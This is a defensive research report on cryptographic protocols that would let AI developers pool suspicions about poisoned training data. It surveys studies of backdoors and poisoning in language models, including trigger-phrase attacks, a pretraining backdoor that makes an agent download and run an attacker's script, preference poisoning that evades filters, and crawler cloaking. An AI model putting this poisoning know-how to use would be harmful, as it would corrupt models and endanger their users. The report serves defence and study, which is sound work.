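# Secure multi-party computation for sharing data-poisoning signals between AI developers

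## The problem and the cryptographic tools

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs while learning only the agreed outputs. It could help defend AI models against data poisoning. Companies that build large language models take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can plant a document meant to corrupt any model later trained on it. A company that has caught such a document could warn its rivals, or several companies could screen new text together. Doing this openly would require them to show one another parts of their training data, which most of them guard closely. MPC could in principle let them make the comparison while keeping the data to themselves. No published system lets AI developers do exactly this, so most of the evidence on whether it would work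 comes from the component protocols and from close analogues, such as research on training one model on the hidden data of several owners.

### How one poisoned page reaches several developers

A poisoned example is a training document that an attacker has planted or altered to make a model trained on it behave as the attacker wants. Some attackers want a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a prompt contains a chosen trigger phrase, then makes it produce output such as nonsense or harmful instructions. Others want to shift the opinions the model expresses. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on web text containing traces of planted comments. The comments favoured one company of a pair, such as Boeing and Airbus, and the models came to favour it too.

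AI developers draw largely on the same supply of web text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, provides 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three open training corpora. To estimate how often a comment planted on someone else's page would end up in such a corpus, Graf and colleagues multiplied three probabilities. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations (they posted nothing on live sites), 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages that reached the filters for format, language and quality passed them. The product is about 0.13%, and 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. As few as 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, so an attacker would need to comment on roughly 190,000 pages, which is within reach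 of automated posting tools.

These figures describe open corpora. Nobody outside the large closed developers knows exactly what they train on, so outsiders can only infer that their training data overlaps. The inference is fair because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost all models train on public data that developers get from existing datasets or by crawling the web.

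Poison can also spread through shared lists of web addresses. Some image datasets contain only addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that domains on such lists expire and anyone can then buy them. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, and anyone who later downloaded those images would have received whatever the new owner chose to serve.

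Cryptographic hashes can defend against this. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a completely different hash. The maintainer publishes a hash of each original file, and users discard any download whose hash doesn't match. Freshly crawled pages can't be checked this way. According to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and allied agencies, crawled data have no trusted curator to catch malicious edits and no original version to hash. The agencies recommend looking for consensus instead. For example, a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites.

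Pooling suspicions across developers would be another sort of consensus, based on how many developers have flagged a document. The number of developers who hold the document means little, since every large crawl contains the same popular pages.

### Why developers hide their corpora

Wan and colleagues scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. Five of their questions concern basic properties of the training data: its size, language mix, subject mix, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could rebuild it. Eight of the 13 companies scored zero on all five. The eight include Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which members exchange safety information.

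xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has argued in court that disclosing information about its training data would help its competitors. In December 2025 it sued to overturn a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law (1)* (2025), xAI calls the datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI has since told an appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect. These claims are weak evidence of the data's value because xAI is a party to the case. A district judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law, and California's lawyers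 say xAI has not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. By late November the appeals court had not ruled. Still, a company that sues to avoid publishing a summary is unlikely to give its rivals a list of individual documents.

A document list would also expose which archives a developer had bought, and so what it thought worth paying for. Many developers have reportedly bought text from publishers and online platforms, but Wan and colleagues found that only IBM names its licensed sources.

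Wan and colleagues believe that current copyright lawsuits also discourage openness about training data. Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. More recently, Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have filed three suits accusing the companies behind Grok of pirating their books for training. If a developer's document list sits on a rival's servers, a plaintiff's lawyers could ask for that too.

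Secrecy is avoidable. IBM answered all of the index's questions about data, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences between companies are largely a matter of choice. But a scheme for sharing poisoning signals has to suit the companies that choose secrecy.

### Four developers with a million fingerprints each

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, each hold a private web corpus. Each also keeps a suspicion list, which contains fingerprints of the documents it has already flagged as possibly poisoned. A fingerprint is a short string computed from a document, in the simplest case a hash of its text. Each list has 2<sup>20</sup> (about one million) entries. Each developer also has a batch of one million candidates, which are documents it is considering for training and wants checked.

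One suspicion list takes up about 34 megabytes at 32 bytes per fingerprint, a common length for a hash. Sending it in the clear to the other three developers would take seconds, as would looking up a million candidates in it. Any private protocol should be compared with this baseline.

The four could compute three kinds of poisoning signal together. An exact match means a candidate's fingerprint equals one on another developer's list. A near match means the candidate is close but not identical to a listed document, which happens when the same planted comment appears below two different articles, or when two developers convert the same page to text with different tools. A detector's score is a program's rating of how suspicious a document looks. For instance, A might want B's detector to rate A's candidates without A revealing the text or B revealing the detector.

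Developers can also use either kind of match to count how many of them have flagged an item. A single flag may be a false alarm, but three are harder to dismiss, at least if the developers built their detectors separately.

### Why exchanging hashes fails

The simplest approach, swapping lists of hashes, would let each of the four developers find out which pages in its own web crawl the others had also collected and distrust. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards to recover a document, but B doesn't need to. It can hash each public web page in its crawl and look up the result in A's list. At ten microseconds a page, checking a billion pages takes one processor core less than three hours.

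Anyone who obtained the list could run the same test. A publisher could hash its own archive to find out whether A had copied it. An attacker could hash their planted pages, see which ones A had caught, and rewrite those.

Mixing a secret key into the hash stops outsiders from testing guesses, but it doesn't stop the four developers, because each needs the key to produce fingerprints that the others can compare. They could instead send their keyed hashes to a neutral matching service that does not have the key. This takes little computation and protects the lists unless any one developer gives the service the key, or the service gives any one developer the hashed lists. Whoever receives them could then test guesses against all four lists.

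Hashes also miss altered copies, since changing one comma produces an unrelated hash. For the same reason, the hash check that Carlini and colleagues recommended for image datasets rejects images that someone has only resized or re-encoded.

Private set intersection (PSI) is a specialised MPC protocol that finds the items common to private sets without revealing the others. Roughly speaking, both sides have to take part in every comparison, so B cannot test guesses against A's list on its own. B can still include guesses in its own batch of candidates, but it is limited to a million per run, and each run needs A's cooperation. Two variants fit the other signals that the four developers want. Over-threshold PSI reveals an item only if at least a set number of parties hold it, and fuzzy PSI also matches items that are close but not identical.

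### Adding up flags without showing them

Many MPC protocols are based on secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces, one per party. The pieces reveal the value only when enough parties combine them.

Suppose the four developers want to know how many of them have flagged a page. Their flags are 1, 0, 1 and 0. They calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101 (any modulus above four would work, since the total cannot exceed four). A splits its 1 into four pieces by picking 17, 58 and 90 at random, then choosing 38 so that the pieces add up to 203, which leaves a remainder of 1. It keeps the 17 and sends one of the remaining pieces to each of the others. B, C and D split their flags in the same way.

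| Developer | Flag | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Piece for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 17 | 58 | 90 | 38 |
| B | 0 | 44 | 3 | 71 | 84 |
| C | 1 | 92 | 60 | 25 | 26 |
| D | 0 | 9 | 77 | 33 | 83 |
| Sum modulo 101 | 2 | 61 | 97 | 17 | 29 |

Each developer adds up the column of pieces it holds and announces the total. The announced totals, 61, 97, 17 and 29, add up to 204, which leaves a remainder of 2. So two developers have flagged the page, and no developer has shown its flag to another. B learns nothing about A's flag from the 58 it received from A, because B was just as likely to receive 58 if A's flag had been 0. Before the announcements, even B, C and D together could not have worked out A's flag, because their three pieces are consistent with a flag of 1 if A kept 17 and a flag of 0 if A kept 16.

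After the announcements, B, C and D can work out A's flag by pooling their own flags, 0, 1 and 0, and subtracting them from the total of 2, which leaves 1. The protocol has not failed, since anyone who knows the total and three of the flags can calculate the fourth. What a party can infer about others' inputs from the correct output alone is called output leakage, and a proof of security does not cover it. MPC hides everything except what follows from the output, as Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) explain in their paper on *UTrace*, a system that traces poison in jointly trained models back to the owner who contributed it. They designed it to name owners rather than individual training samples, partly because a score for each sample could help someone work out whether a given document was in the training set. Four developers who exchanged a detector's scores would face a similar risk.

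The example sum also assumes that every party follows the protocol. Semi-honest parties do so but try to learn more from what they see, while malicious parties may deviate in any way. If D announces 30 instead of 29, the total becomes 3 and the others cannot tell that it is wrong. Protocols that withstand malicious parties usually need more computation or communication.

A protocol's collusion threshold is the largest number of parties that can pool what they see without breaking its guarantee. For the sum, the threshold is three out of four. B, C and D can together work out A's flag from the total, but they learn nothing more from the pieces they hold. Other protocols need an honest majority, a distinction that Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) draw in *SafeNet*, a study of poisoning in jointly trained models. With four developers, at least three must be honest, so any two who colluded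 could break the guarantee.

The developers can leave the computation to a few servers. In the arrangement that Chaudhari and colleagues study, data owners send pieces of their data to these servers. Each server receives only random-looking numbers, so a poisoned example is hard to spot by inspection. Any check for poison on data in this form has to run inside the protocol, on the pieces.

The four could instead use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden from the machine's operator. They would send their lists to a matching program inside the TEE and get back only the matches. This would mean relying on the chip's design and its manufacturer, whereas MPC relies on mathematics and on limits to collusion. The NSA and its partners recommend both MPC and secure enclaves (another name for TEEs), but warn that the computing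 power privacy-preserving techniques need may limit their use in practice.

### What the evidence has to settle

Whether A, B, C and D should build any of this depends partly on whether real poison leaves a signal, some text or pattern that a second developer could match or score, or whether an attacker can vary each copy enough to leave nothing in common. If there is a signal, the developers need to know what the security proofs guarantee about the protocol that computes it, and against which kinds of misbehaviour. They also need to know how much time and data traffic the protocol needs, given that the insecure version takes seconds. Finally, they need to know who learns what from the answers, since a correct total of 2 was already enough for three developers to expose the fourth.

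## Which poisoning attacks leave something to match

Private set intersection can warn A about a candidate only if another developer had a reason to flag the same poison and the two copies have something in common. No protocol can ensure either condition. An attacker has to repeat something, because a language model learns a behaviour from many examples in training. From easiest to hardest to match, the repeated element may be a whole page, a short phrase, a claim in hundreds of different wordings, or a pattern too faint for any reader to notice.

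### The 250-document attack

In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), then the largest experiment on poisoning during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from mostly web text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard corpus for each size held about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times.

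Each poisoned document began with an excerpt of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random nonsense for the model to imitate. Souly and colleagues measured whether it did so using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

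Poisoned documents make up a tiny share of these corpora. They averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the smallest model's standard corpus. For the largest model, with 260 billion tokens, it is 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000.

Web collections are bigger still. The pool of web pages behind *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, holds 9.7 billion documents after duplicates were removed. If 250 poisoned documents were still enough at that scale, which nobody has tested, one document in 39 million would be poisoned. A random batch of one million documents would have about one chance in 40 of containing any poison, so spot checks are close to useless. The four developers would have to check some 9,700 such batches to cover the pool, so the resources needed to check each document matter a great deal.

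Matching would do little against this attack. The excerpts and the nonsense differ between poisoned documents, so hashes of whole documents won't match, and only the trigger phrase recurs. A and B would still get a match if both had crawled the same poisoned page. But a long run of random tokens is among the most conspicuous kinds of poison, and A could look for it on its own.

Other behaviours seem to need far more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models during pretraining, then trained them on clean data to run commands on a user's computer. A rare string was meant to trigger a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.1% of the corpus, the largest model issued the command on 20% of test prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded.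 With 2,500 documents, the figure was 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact ratio means little, but 250 documents would probably have achieved almost nothing. A trigger made of ordinary file paths containing a company's name succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with about 500,000 documents. An attacker who has to plant hundreds of thousands of documents also gives developers many more chances to catch one.

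Hu and colleagues had a language model write the documents on thousands of topics and in 50 styles, each stating in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command. They say this leaves "little signal for signature- or anomaly-based filters" when the trigger is also an ordinary file path. That is true of whole documents, but every document contained the same command pointing to the same web address, because the poisoned model had to memorise it. A developer who caught one document could put the address on its suspicion list, and the others could search their corpora for it. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could plant an equally durable backdoor without a fixed string.

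### Whether two developers hold the same copies

A shared warning is useful to A only if A has the poison too. HalfLife, the method Graf and colleagues used to estimate how much planted text reaches a corpus, can help estimate how likely that is. Once a comment is on a page, it has about a 4% chance of ending up in the training data. Most of the loss happens in filtering, where 28.8% of pages with comments passed the format rules, 40.4% of those passed the language check, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality score. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often than pages with planted ones, so the filters mostly rejected pages for reasons unrelated to the poison. These rates come from one public pipeline, and a closed developer's filters may behave differently.

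At that rate, an attacker has to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 into A's corpus. If B starts from the same crawl and uses the same filters, it will hold the same 250. If B's filters keep and reject pages independently of A's, it will hold about 4% of them, or ten. In the independent case, a rule that requires flags from three of the four developers would match one or two documents, even if every developer's detector caught every poisoned document.

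Real pipelines lie somewhere in between. Developers who want only English text all discard the same non-English pages, but they judge quality differently. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) examined two popular quality filters for English web text. Each removed around 90% of the crawl and recovered only about 10% of the high-quality text, so two developers could start from the same crawl and keep largely different pages.

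Measurements of finished corpora vary just as much. Alrashed and Orabona (2025) found in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* that more than 40% of the tokens in the major Arabic web corpora duplicate text in another of those corpora. They treat the overlap as a sign of quality, and their model trained on the shared documents did slightly better than one trained on the best single corpus. By contrast, 88% of the documents in *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages and PDFs, have no likely match in the reference datasets. Nobody has published such a comparison for the large developers' private corpora.

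The developers could raise the overlap by scanning and fingerprinting the raw crawl before filtering it. B's list would then include poisoned pages that B's filters would discard but A's would keep. However, the developers would have to process many more documents. The *Olmo 3* pool had 38.7 billion before deduplication, four times the final number.

Removing duplicates also changes what attackers do. If exact copies are deleted, someone who publishes the same page ten thousand times gets only one copy into training. This step alone cut the *Olmo 3* pool to 12.8 billion documents. A comment repeated under different articles gets past this step because the pages differ, and Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicate documents made no difference to how many planted comments survived. But the *Olmo 3* team also cut repeated passages out of otherwise different documents, which gives an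 attacker a reason to reword each copy.

Attackers can reword planted text with little effort. Graf and colleagues had a language model draft planted comments and concluded that mass-producing versions with no duplicates is feasible. They also tested the effect of having a model rewrite web text in cleaner English, which developers commonly do to improve training data. Nonsense survived the rewriting in 1.2% of documents, while false claims in fluent prose survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore accidentally removes most of the nonsense, which is also the easiest poison to spot. Fuzzy PSI could match lightly edited copies of a claim, but thoroughly reworded copies share only their meaning. Developers who rewrite their data would also have to fingerprint it before rewriting, or even identical pages would stop matching.

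### Poison that never repeats

Some people are already poisoning the web. Poison Fountain, a service that opened in December 2025, produces text and code with deliberate errors, and website owners can set their servers to pass AI crawlers' requests on to it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service's developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026 and promotes it in a dedicated Reddit forum. This is good evidence that some people want to damage AI models, but much weaker evidence that they succeed. Only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions the researchers found in communities devoted to the conflict over AI involved poisoning, and they did not train a model on the service's output to test its effect.

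Poison Fountain generates new text for every request. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl captured its feed 14 times and stored 14 different documents. One blogger's crawler trap reuses a small set of pages, so 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents, and one page appeared under 13 addresses. Exact matching would work well on the blogger's trap but not at all on Poison Fountain.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a smaller fingerprint that might still work by collecting 2,000 of the service's responses and checking which strings recurred. Every planted error that their annotators had confirmed, such as an invented function name or a nonexistent sports team, appeared exactly once. The recurring strings were harmless, such as licence notices and real function names, and searching for them would flag unpoisoned code all over the web. They eventually traced the poison through Common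 Crawl's records of which addresses it had visited, which worked because the service's address was public. A site that forwards requests to Poison Fountain serves the poison under its own ordinary-looking address.

Detectors also performed poorly. Annotators found errors in 66.5% of the code they checked, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. The service's prose passed at rates from 0.1% to 50.8% depending on the pipeline, which again suggests that developers with different filters would end up with different poison. Zhang and colleagues also asked six language models to find the errors. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.92. Combining several developers' detectors would help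 if they made different mistakes, but nobody has tested that on this material.

### Poison that detectors cannot see

An attack on fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from sample questions and answers, leaves even less to find. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a model a liking for a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They then discarded every answer with a detectable reference to the target. Other models they fine-tuned on the remaining answers still began to name the target as their favourite.

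None of the 11 defences tried on the data reliably stopped the attack. One of them, deleting a random tenth of the data, served as a control.

- Four filters, based on unusual word counts or a language model acting as judge, caught less than 6% of the poisoned samples, about as many as they wrongly flagged in clean data. Two of the four had been tailored to the attack. The basic versions of both methods caught every sample of a conventional backdoor with a strange trigger word.
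- Paraphrasing every answer weakened the attack. GPT-4.1 still named the target or something closely related in 37% to 74% of tests, depending on the target, compared with 55% to 90% under the control.
- Four statistical methods that look for outliers left the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini naming the exact target in 30% to 82% of tests.
- A classifier trained on samples of the actual poison stopped one attack out of four.

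If four developers each have a detector that does no better than chance, sharing the scores gives them nothing. But the threat is narrower than these numbers suggest. Draganov and colleagues poisoned the entire dataset in their main experiments. They found that success depends on the percentage of poisoned samples, whereas Souly and colleagues found that it depends on the number of poisoned documents. Someone whose comments make up a millionth of a web corpus is unlikely to succeed with the attack Draganov and colleagues tested. The more realistic route is a fine-tuning dataset that developers buy or download, or one that a participant contributes to joint training.

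Exact matching is useful in that case, because developers who download the same dataset hold identical records. They still need a reason to flag those records, which the trained model's behavior could provide. When Draganov and colleagues questioned one poisoned model directly, a language model judging the replies found something unusual in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. The judge did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. A developer who noticed the odd preference and traced it to a dataset could list the records, and a plain comparison of hashes would then show other developers whether they had them.

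### Pages that differ by visitor or by date

Poison Fountain relies on cloaking, which means serving different content to different visitors. A site can recognise a crawler by the name it declares, by its network address, or by its failure to run the scripts on a page (*A Whole New World*, 2025). If a site serves poison only to developer A, no other developer has a copy, so matching on content finds nothing.

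The developers could compare by web address instead. Each would submit an address with a fingerprint of the page it received, and the protocol would report the addresses where the fingerprints differ. If a site singled out A, only A's fingerprint would differ from the others. If a site forwarded requests to Poison Fountain, all four fingerprints would be different. The comparison would also expose pages that changed between one developer's visit and the next, as happens when someone buys an expired domain. A single developer can run a version of this check alone. Graf and colleagues recommend comparing snapshots of a page from successive crawls and treating new user comments as a risk.

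Comparing fingerprints would miss cloaking that shows every AI crawler the same poisoned page, because all four fingerprints would match. To catch it, a developer has to fetch the page again while posing as an ordinary browser, which it can do without the other developers.

False alarms are the main difficulty. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 4,705 popular sites in October 2026. Within a minute or two, they visited each site once under the name of each of several AI crawlers and several times as a browser. About a quarter of the sites refused the crawlers that collect training data. Around 4% sent those crawlers altered content, but 2.9% did the same to a made-up bot. Only four sites sent AI visitors, but not browsers, text addressed to AI systems, and one of those was a news publisher inserting a bank's advertising.

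Ordinary pages change constantly. Chen and colleagues found that a simple comparison flags 7.2% of sites by chance, or about 340 sites in their sample, compared with those four. Developers who crawl weeks apart would see many more harmless changes. The hash check that Carlini and colleagues recommended has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues addressed it by visiting each page repeatedly with a browser to learn how much it varies on its own. This kept false alarms below 1% of sites and still recovered 97% of the changes they planted in a test. Four developers would need a similar baseline, and they would need to look for near matches instead of exact ones.

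Still, this is one of the better cases for pooling. Chen and colleagues could use a crawler's name but not its network address, so they would have missed any site that checks the address. The only record of what such a site serves to A's crawler is in A's corpus.

### Where pooling helps

The entries below compare what four developers could find together with what each could find alone. Nobody has tested a pooled screen against any of these attacks, so the entries are inferences from the experiments.

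| Attack | Exact match | Near match | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text on many pages | Adds warnings about pages that several developers crawled | Adds the most: finds the text under other articles | Adds little: one developer can count the repeats |
| Nonsense after a trigger phrase | Adds warnings about pages that several developers crawled | Adds nothing, unless the developers fingerprint short phrases | Adds nothing: one developer can find the nonsense |
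| One claim or command in many wordings | Adds warnings about shared pages, and about a command or web address that recurs | Adds something for light edits, little for thorough rewording | May add something if the detectors make different mistakes |
| New text for every request | Adds nothing on content, but comparing copies by address exposes it | Adds nothing on content | May add something if the detectors make different mistakes |
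| A hidden preference in fine-tuning data | Adds a warning once one developer has traced the problem to a shared dataset | Adds the same warning for edited copies of that dataset | Adds nothing: the detectors do no better than chance |
| Poison for one crawler only, or from a certain date | Adds nothing on content, but comparing copies by address exposes it | Adds tolerance for harmless changes when comparing by address | Adds a second opinion on the text, if A lets others' detectors rate it |

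## What the security proofs guarantee and what they leave out

When two developers hold copies of the same poison, a security proof can assure them that the matching protocol reveals the match and nothing more. "Nothing more" is hard to define because B may already suspect that A's list contains pages from a notorious spam site, and no protocol can remove that suspicion. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains the standard solution. Cryptographers describe an imaginary world that is secure by definition, then prove that an attacker gains nothing from the real protocol that they could not have gained in the imaginary world.

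### The imaginary trusted party

In the imaginary world, an incorruptible outsider collects everyone's inputs, does the calculation and gives each party its answer. The ideal functionality is the written description of what this outsider does. For the four developers, it could be:

- Inputs: each developer *i* submits a suspicion list *L<sub>i</sub>* of 2<sup>20</sup> fingerprints and a batch *Q<sub>i</sub>* of one million candidates' fingerprints.
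- Function: for each candidate *q* in *Q<sub>i</sub>*, count the other developers who have flagged it, *c<sub>i</sub>*(*q*) = |{*j* ≠ *i* : *q* ∈ *L<sub>j</sub>*}|.
- Outputs: developer *i* alone receives the candidates for which *c<sub>i</sub>*(*q*) ≥ *k*. The four agree on *k* beforehand.
- Openly revealed: who took part, the value of *k*, the sizes of the lists and batches, and whether anyone stopped the run.

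The last line includes sizes because, as Lindell points out, protocols always leak input length to some extent. A developer with a shorter list can pad it with random strings so that the others learn only the maximum length.

The proof assumes all these choices, and published protocols are built on different ones. *Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar, 2024) addresses the closest analogue to the four developers' problem: removing duplicate text from the private datasets of several clients who are about to train a model together. In the core step of its protocol, a client learns which items it shares with each of the others individually, because only some of them may hold a given duplicate. The protocol in *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function*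 (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead finds only the items that every party holds, so it would miss a page that three of the four developers had flagged. Both protocols have security proofs, but neither computes the function above.

### Faking what a party sees

Suppose for now that every party follows the protocol. B's view consists of its input, its random choices and all the messages it receives. The protocol is secure if a program called a simulator, given only B's input and output, can produce a fake view that nobody can distinguish from a real one. B could have run that program alone, so it learns nothing from the real messages beyond what its input and output reveal.

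In symbols, let *x* be the four inputs, *f* the function and *G* any group of developers who pool what they see. The security parameter *n* is, roughly, the length of the cryptographic keys. The protocol is private against *G* if there is an efficient simulator *S<sub>G</sub>* such that, for all inputs *x*,

{*S<sub>G</sub>*(*x<sub>G</sub>*, *f<sub>G</sub>*(*x*), *n*)} ≈ {view<sub>*G*</sub>(*x*, *n*)}

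Here *x<sub>G</sub>* and *f<sub>G</sub>*(*x*) are the group's own inputs and outputs. The sign ≈ means that no efficient program can distinguish the two sides with more than a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial *p*, it is smaller than 1/*p*(*n*) once *n* is large enough. The parties must also get the right answer, except with negligible probability. This version works for deterministic functions, such as matching and counting.

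The flag count from the first section has a simple simulator. B's flag was 0 and the total was 2. B split its flag into 44, 3, 71 and 84, keeping the 3. It received the pieces 58, 60 and 77, and heard A, C and D announce 61, 17 and 29. The simulator is given only the 0 and the 2. It splits the 0 as B would, say into the same four pieces, and picks three incoming pieces at random, say 12, 80 and 5. B's total is then 3 + 12 + 80 + 5 = 100. The simulator picks random totals for A and C, say 40 and 66, and gives D the 99 that makes all four add up to 2 modulo 101. In a real run, every such set of numbers is equally likely, so even unlimited computing power could not distinguish the simulated numbers from real ones.

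The simulator for a coalition of B, C and D receives their flags and the total. It works out A's flag from these and then plays A's part honestly, so the proof succeeds even though the output reveals A's flag to the coalition.

PSI protocols usually have a weaker guarantee than the flag count because their security relies on problems that are hard but not impossible to solve. Proofs can also be wrong, and cryptographers have found attacks that the proofs of published PSI protocols had missed.

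### When a party cheats

A protocol proven secure against semi-honest parties may offer no protection once a party deviates from it. In Lindell's example, a receiver should learn only one of a sender's two secret bits. The receiver has to generate two numbers, one of them by a method that leaves it unable to unlock the second bit. If it uses the other method for both numbers, it learns both bits and the sender can't detect it. Lindell also notes that the semi-honest assumption makes some hard problems trivial. For instance, a party can prove a statement just by asserting it.

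The definition for malicious parties therefore compares whole runs. In the imaginary world, the honest parties send the trusted party their real inputs. The cheater may send its own, substitute another of the same length, or refuse to take part. The trusted party gives the cheater its output first, and the cheater then decides whether the others get theirs. Lindell explains that this last concession is generally unavoidable without an honest majority. The protocol π is secure if, for every efficient attacker *R* on the real protocol, there is an efficient attacker *S* in the imaginary world such that

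{IDEAL<sub>*f*,*S*</sub>(*x*, *n*)} ≈ {REAL<sub>π,*R*</sub>(*x*, *n*)}

Each side contains the attacker's output and the honest parties' outputs. A cheater in the real protocol can achieve only what it could have achieved by choosing its input and perhaps stopping the run.

This rules out some useful ways to cheat. D cannot announce a wrong total, which it could do in the flag count. It also cannot make its list depend on A's during a run, so it can't copy A's flags without seeing them to raise a count from one to two. It can still copy flags between runs, by adding those shown in its last output to its next list.

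The basic definition covers protocols that run one after another. Running many at once requires a stronger definition, called universal composability. This matters to the four developers, who would have thousands of batches to check and would probably want to check them in parallel.

The table shows how the guarantee for four developers depends on what they assume about one another.

| Assumption | What a suitable protocol can guarantee | What breaks it |
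|---|---|---|
| All four follow the protocol | Each learns only its own output, and up to three can pool their views without learning more | One developer that deviates |
| At most one cheats, so there is an honest majority | Privacy and correct answers, which the cheater cannot stop the others from receiving | Two developers that collude |
| Up to three cheat together | Privacy and correct answers for the fourth, but any cheater can stop the run | A break in the underlying cryptography |
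| A helper server colludes with nobody | Privacy even if three developers pool their views | A helper that shares what it sees with one developer |

The semi-honest assumption is weak for competing firms, but it has some value. Lindell says it can suffice when parties essentially trust each other but want no record of their inputs to exist elsewhere. A wants to avoid such a record because it worries that a plaintiff's lawyers could ask a rival for A's list, but it doesn't have that kind of trust in the rival. Even if all four companies mean well, one hacker or employee who alters the software would break the assumption.

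An honest majority is also a strong assumption, because two of the four developers can break it without conspiring. A hacker who breaches two companies sees everything they could have pooled, and a merger would have the same effect. A developer is safest with a protocol that stays secure even if the other three all cheat, because the developer then doesn't have to trust any of them.

Ling and colleagues compare eight earlier protocols for matching among several parties. Only two resist malicious parties at all, and one of those covers only some of the participants. Their own protocol resists malicious parties in any role, provided that the party acting as sender does not collude with the party acting as receiver. Among four parties, if A is the sender and B the receiver, the protocol withstands B, C and D acting together, but not A and B. Ling and colleagues can therefore truthfully list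 a collusion threshold of three out of four, even though this one pair can break the guarantee. The developers would have to give the two roles to the companies least likely to collude with each other, or give one role to an outsider.

### Who could be the helper

Abadi and colleagues use a third-party helper to compare the clients' encrypted items, and their protocol tolerates collusion among all but one of the clients. The helper never receives readable text or keys, and it learns at most how many items match. They use a trusted execution environment (TEE) as the helper but trust it only to follow the protocol and not to collude, since researchers have broken into TEEs such as Intel's SGX. They say any server that meets the same conditions could replace it.

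The developers would then have to trust that the helper shares nothing with any of the four. The protocol's messages would not reveal such sharing, so that trust has to come from contracts, audits and the helper's own interests.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, is an obvious candidate, but it depends on the companies whose data it would have to keep separate. The UK AI Security Institute has studied poisoning with Anthropic and sells no models, though some developers may hesitate to give a government even encrypted lists. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, the biggest cloud companies, are poor candidates because they train models themselves. An accounting firm or a university has less at stake.

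The developers could also secret-share their lists among several helpers, so that a court order served on one helper would yield no readable data. Preventing collusion among the helpers seems easier than building trust between rivals, because the developers can choose helpers with different owners in different countries.

### False lists

The security proofs in all of these models allow a developer to enter false data. In Lindell's definition for malicious parties, the trusted outsider accepts whatever the cheater sends, and the answer only has to be correct for that input. Ling and colleagues' functionality accepts any set from a corrupted party up to a size limit, which is higher than the limit for honest parties. Bartusek, Garg and colleagues (2025) call this lack of restriction a common problem in practical uses of secure computation. The semi-honest definition has the same gap. It assumes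 that a party uses the input it has, but someone at the company decides what goes on the list before the protocol starts.

A better matching protocol would not help the other developers detect false entries. If D adds a thousand clean pages to its list and otherwise follows the rules, it sends exactly the same messages as an honest developer who had flagged those pages, so the others cannot tell the two apart.

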